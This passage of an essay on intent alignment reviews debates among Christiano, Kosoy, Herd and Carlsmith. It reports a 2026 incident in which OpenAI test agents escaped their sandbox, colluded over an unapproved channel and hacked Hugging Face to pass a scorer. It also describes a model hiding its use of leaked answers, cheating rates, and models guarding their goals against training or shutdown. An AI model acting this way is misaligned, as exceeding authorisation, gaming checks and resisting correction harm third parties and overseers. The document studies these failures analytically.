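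*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, suggests that competence might also directly change an AI's motives. An AI that was good enough at philosophy might be uncertain about morality and try to keep its options open, rather than blindly do what humans intend. One reader replied that this may assume AIs are natural agents, with their own aims from the start.

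### Kosoy on guarantees

Kosoy objected that intent alignment is badly defined and, to the extent that it can be defined, too weak. She used an inverse reinforcement learning example to argue that whether an AI counts as aligned depends on how we interpret the AI. Shah thought most cases would be fairly clear to someone with all the information.

To show that intent alignment is a weak condition, Kosoy imagined an AI, Alpha, that wants to help its user, and a malicious superintelligence, Beta, that runs simulations resembling Alpha's world. Alpha comes to believe that it is probably in one of these simulations, where the user would approve some irreversible action. But Alpha is in the real world, and it does enormous damage by taking the action while trying to do what the user wants. Shah thought this possible but surprising, especially if developers had trained Alpha to accept correction.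 Kosoy answered that Shah was relying on a second condition, so intent alignment could not be enough.

Kosoy would rather prove a "subjective regret bound", a limit on how far an AI can fall short, from the user's point of view, of the best it could have done. The proof would rest on explicit assumptions about the world. Shah objected that the guarantee would depend entirely on those assumptions. He compared it to a proof that a bridge is safe, written by engineers who had never thought of resonance. Kosoy replied that resonance follows from the ordinary equations of motion, so a proof with realistic assumptions about the forces on the bridge would cover it even if the engineers had never heard of it.

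Kosoy is right about the danger, and Christiano's own list of mistakes allows for it. Shah claimed that work on motives would prevent a large share of disasters sooner. He imagined Kosoy answering that intent alignment might cut the risk from 10% to 3%, while her programme might cut it to 1%. On those figures, if failure leaves the risk at 10%, her programme lowers the expected risk more only if its chance of success is more than about 78% as high as intent alignment's. Neither had a way to estimate those chances.

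### Obedience to bad operators

Christiano's definition doesn't require H to be good or wise. If H wants to seize power, an aligned AI will try to help. Herd calls this one of the biggest problems with instruction-following, and the problem grows as more people control AGIs of their own. Some critics argue that solving intent alignment first could make things worse, because whoever controls the first obedient AGIs will have a reason to obstruct AI that serves society as a whole.

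One commenter on Herd's 2024 essay was less worried. He expected many AIs to serve many users, much as businesses serve customers now, and thought compromise would usually be less risky than conquest, even for a powerful AGI. Herd replied that this changes once AGIs can improve themselves, because someone will eventually tell theirs to take over the world before anyone else's does, and the first to try may have a large advantage.

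Another reader wanted the AI to weigh how each request would affect other people, because just training it to refuse certain requests had proved easy to get around. To do this well, the AI would have to understand and apply human values, which brings back much of the problem Herd hoped to postpone. Herd granted that developers might mix the two approaches, but had expected them to give obedience priority so that they could still correct the AI.

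Herd's best reply is that developers would still choose an AGI's goals even if they knew how to align it with good values. He finds it hard to see how anyone could invent a technique for giving an AGI good values that its developers couldn't also use to make it follow their orders. He expects the people in charge to prefer an AGI that follows orders, and hopes they will use it to help solve value alignment. That plan depends on them being willing to give up control later.

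In *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, Joe Rogero says he thinks a dictator could lock in power with AGI only after someone had almost completely solved alignment. He thinks a dictator who aimed for simple obedience before then would probably lose control of the AGI, and everyone would die. If Rogero is right, bad operators are a less pressing danger, but obedience is not the easier target.

In *My research agenda and work* (2026), Herd still "weakly" believes that the problems of instruction-following are easier in sum than those of value alignment. But the danger of leaving people in charge of such powerful systems has shifted his hopes substantially back towards AGI with good values. He thinks OpenAI and Google DeepMind lean towards instruction-following, with large exceptions for requests their models must refuse. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude seems to him to aim mainly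 at good values while also putting human control first, and he suspects the company has not made up its mind.

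## The case that it leaves the motivation problem unsolved

Knowing what someone wants is different from trying to provide it. A con artist may understand a victim better than the victim's family does. Similarly, the AI that wanted only computing power modelled its doctor well but wasn't trying to help. Moving up Yudkowsky's hierarchy improves the model, but the hierarchy assumes an AGI that is already aligned, so it doesn't explain how to make an AI use its model for the doctor's benefit. Christiano's definition adds the missing requirement, that the AI must be trying to do what the doctor wants, but doesn't explain how to build an AI that meets it.

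Critics argue that an AI ordered to do what we mean will act on the order only if it already has the goal of following such orders. Its developers have to give it that goal before it is clever enough to help them. A finished superintelligence could work out what its developers should have done, and how much the result would horrify them, without having any reason to change. Critics use the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care" to answer the argument that an AI is too stupid to be dangerous if it can't understand the order and will obey if it can.

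Training an AI to care about what people mean is harder than training it to care about other things a capable AI needs, such as having accurate beliefs and making plans that work. Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, so almost any training for success will encourage them. But caring about what people mean helps mostly when those people are watching, and an AI that only appears to care will do just as well then.

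The argument took shape when people imagined programmers writing a goal by hand for an AI that did not yet understand much. Developers instead train language models to predict huge amounts of human writing before training them to behave as assistants. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he discussed this, points out that a model therefore understands helpfulness and honesty early on, which makes these concepts more likely to shape its motives. Humans had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so evolution could not use that concept to shape their motives. But Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand honesty without being honest.

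### Replies from the definition and from language models

Christiano could accept nearly all of this. He wrote his definition to separate the problem of motives from other problems, and a definition doesn't have to solve the problem it describes. The objection has more force against people who expect AIs to become intent-aligned simply by getting better at understanding their users.

A more ambitious reply is that language models already do what people want. In an online debate, one participant stressed that models of GPT-4's generation not only understand instructions but carry them out as people intend. The participant added that these models let people shut them down and don't pursue long-term goals unless trained to. The participant thought alignment was still unsolved but was turning out easier than many had expected.

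An opponent answered that good behaviour from weak AIs was no surprise. Bostrom had predicted in *Superintelligence* that AIs might seem safer as they became smarter, until one became capable enough to stop cooperating, which he called a "treacherous turn". Such an AI need not have been pretending. If its goal is to make its sponsor happy, it may please the sponsor in ordinary ways until it realises it could put electrodes in the sponsor's brain. The opponent added that the models of the time could barely act as agents that pursue a goal over many steps, so they weren't the kind of AI that had worried people. The defender predicted that over the next few years models would become more agentic and remain about as easy to correct.

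*The Hugging Face Incident*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why that prediction might fail. A model that has only learned to predict text will imitate a kind assistant if asked to. But companies now also train models on long tasks such as coding and hacking, and reward them for succeeding. This may give a model the goal of success itself, which it may pursue in ways its developers never intended.

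### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI agent can exploit a particular software flaw. Some agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw and had been warned that it would fail if it did anything else. About 1,200 agents found an unapproved way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

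Most of the agents seem to have joined because they wanted to pass the test. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in how the automated scorer worked, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained their answers in the permitted way. They attacked another company to get past this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

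Wijk and colleagues write that the agents "realized this activity was out of scope and unethical" but joined because they thought it would be useful to the group. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, which the agent that proposed it then dropped. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting humans, and none of them did.

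The agents understood at least some of what their users would dislike, which is more than Yudkowsky requires at the bottom of his hierarchy, but this understanding rarely stopped them. This is close to what critics mean by knowing without caring, although the veto suggests that some agents cared a little.

Early commentary described the incident differently. Experts who spoke to Live Science cautioned against seeing a malicious agenda, since the models appeared to have pursued the task OpenAI gave them. Fortune (2026) also stressed that the models had not chosen their own goal. ExploitGym's public prompt partly supports this view, because it restricts what the final answer may rely on but gives less guidance on how an agent may look for it. In a hacking test, getting around the rules might even seem to be the skill the testers want to measure.

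However, Wijk and colleagues saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, though they looked for this in only 10 to 30 transcripts. OpenAI did supply the goal, but that is not enough to make the agents intent-aligned. *The Hugging Face Incident* points out that an AI that turned the whole world into paperclips because someone had asked for as many as possible would also be following its orders. Under Christiano's definition, the agents must have been trying to do what OpenAI wanted. An agent that knows its user has not authorised an action, and takes it anyway to get a pass, is not trying to do what its user wants.

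OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the behaviour to training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident. The company knew what it wanted from its models but was also rewarding them for something else without noticing.

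### How far the incident can be trusted as evidence

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software it uses in its products, and their tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. This is good news for customers, but it is weaker evidence about the models' motives. An employee who breaks into other firms unless reminded not to is hardly trying to do what his employer wants. On Christiano's view that a system can be aligned in one situation and unaligned in another, the instructions may have moved the models from a situation where they were unaligned to one where they were aligned.

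Many of the tasks were also impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An agent that can't pass honestly has an unusually strong reason to cheat, but one trying to do what OpenAI wanted could have reported that the task was impossible, which would have been useful to know.

The influence of other agents is a better excuse. Once the agents could exchange messages, they received requests and assignments that they may have taken for instructions, and OpenAI had trained its models to work together in some settings. Some agents may therefore have been confused about who their operator was. This resembles Rogero's case of a programmer who hijacks the channel for instructions, except that here the hijackers were copies of the same AI.

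The investigation itself is also open to doubt. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and may have lied without anyone noticing. The investigators did not closely check its counts of the agents' motives. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

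Before their report came out, Tim Hua and Aditya Singh had raised a more basic doubt in *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*. Their first question for OpenAI was whether the model knew that OpenAI didn't want it to hack Hugging Face. They proposed telling the model that researchers would be watching its progress closely. If it then misbehaved less, this would suggest that it knew its behavior was unwanted.

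The written reasoning that Wijk and colleagues found answers much of the question, at least for the agents they quote. The experiment would still be worth running, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. But the result could be ambiguous, because a warning about close monitoring might itself give the model new information by suggesting that the researchers were worried about cheating.

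An earlier case at Anthropic avoids some of these difficulties. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test while Anthropic was trying out a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The tool showed Mythos working out how to hide what it had done, although Mythos did not know that anyone could read its internal activity. One case can't show how common such behaviour is, but it suggests that a model can know it is breaking the rules and carry on.

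### Cheating rates and a model that protects its goals

Other tests show that cheating is not limited to one research model. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, at rates between 8% and 14%. The models usually didn't try to cheat, but that doesn't reveal their motive. A model may hold back because it wants to do what the user wants, or because it suspects that someone is watching. Even a model that tried to cheat only 8% of the time would have about a 57% chance of trying at least once in ten tests, if each occasion were independent.

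A model that protected its goals from training would be harder to classify than one that cheats. For example, a model might think about how its actions during training will shape future models, and act to preserve goals it believes its developers want.

Suppose a model believes that its developers want it to be cautious about medical advice, and it exaggerates its caution during training so that training won't make it less cautious. By Christiano's definition, the model might well be aligned. If it does this because the developers want caution, it resembles Christiano's apple-buyer, who is aligned even when wrong about which fruit is wanted. It should stop as soon as the developers say they want less caution. If it has come to value caution for its own sake, it will keep exaggerating, and it isn't aligned, even if it first adopted the goal to please them.

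The two models would behave identically until the developers changed their minds. Both would also interfere with training, which is one of the main ways developers correct a model. Most developers would presumably object to this interference more than to a small loss of caution, so even the aligned model would be seriously mistaken about what developers want.

### What instilling the motive would take

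Training can also produce a motive that is close to the right one but works against it. For example, Herd worries that an AI might guard its current task, because developers train current models to fulfil the last instruction they received. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* gives the example of an AI that won't let anyone stop it from fetching the coffee.

Herd's remedy is to rank shutdown and future instructions above the current task. But an AI that values future instructions might coerce its user into giving some, so it would need a further order not to. Developers would also have to decide whether it should shut down when its user is missing, or when it merely thinks the user would probably want it to. Herd expects training an AI to have these priorities to be harder than writing them into every instruction. But written priorities only work if the AI is already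 motivated to follow written instructions.

An AI that met Christiano's definition would have much less reason to resist being stopped. It would be fetching coffee because H wanted some, so if H told it to stop, it would normally have no reason to continue. The problem arises because developers train for task completion, which is easier to measure than motivation.

Carlsmith's essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* divides controlling an AI's motives into four steps. First, developers must get the AI to follow instructions in situations where it can't do catastrophic harm. Second, they must make sure it isn't faking good behaviour there to mislead them. Third, they must get it to follow instructions in situations where it could escape human control. Fourth, the instructions must rule out escaping.

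Carlsmith thinks the central difficulty is that nobody can safely test the third step. Developers would have to give the AI a real chance to seize power, and if it did, they couldn't try again. He still thinks trust is possible, since he is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him even though the friend has never had the opportunity. But developers may reward bad behaviour by mistake, as OpenAI did, and they understand little of how their models work internally.

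Unlike people who study humans, AI researchers can run the same AI through an enormous number of situations and see what changes its behaviour. Carlsmith hopes that such experiments and better tools for reading a model's internal workings will make the third step manageable. He expects the first three steps to need significant scientific progress, much of it with help from AIs, and isn't sure that his outline deserves to be called a plan.

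The Hugging Face agents failed at the first step. Carlsmith expects the fourth to be comparatively easy, because most reasonable instructions clearly exclude things like sabotage. The agents did recognise that the attack was out of bounds, but they went ahead with it in a test environment that OpenAI had designed to be safe but that turned out to be unsafe.

Carlsmith is still more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that current training gives AIs strange, inhuman drives that will prove catastrophic in more powerful systems. Carlsmith accepts that even slightly wrong values would be disastrous in an AI that remade the world to suit them, but he thinks safe instruction-following tolerates much more error. An AI that follows instructions safely mainly has to refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown,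 and it doesn't matter much if its reasons are odd. Similarly, an image classifier can recognise cats reliably enough to be useful even though it doesn't process pictures as people do. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, as Carlsmith understands them, that an AI that accepts correction is the better target for now, but they expect attempts to build one to fail.

Carlsmith also complains that pessimists treat bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. By that standard, the many tests in which the AI Security Institute saw no attempt to cheat should count as evidence alongside the Hugging Face attack. Before the attack, he observed that when models misbehaved, they were mostly pursuing goals people could recognise, such as finishing the task. The attack fits that pattern.

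How much error people can tolerate also depends on whether AIs go wrong separately or together. If one agent in a hundred breaks the rules, the other 99 may report it. But once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on their shared message board quickly joined in. Nearly all of them were copies of the same model, so they probably shared any flaw in their motives.
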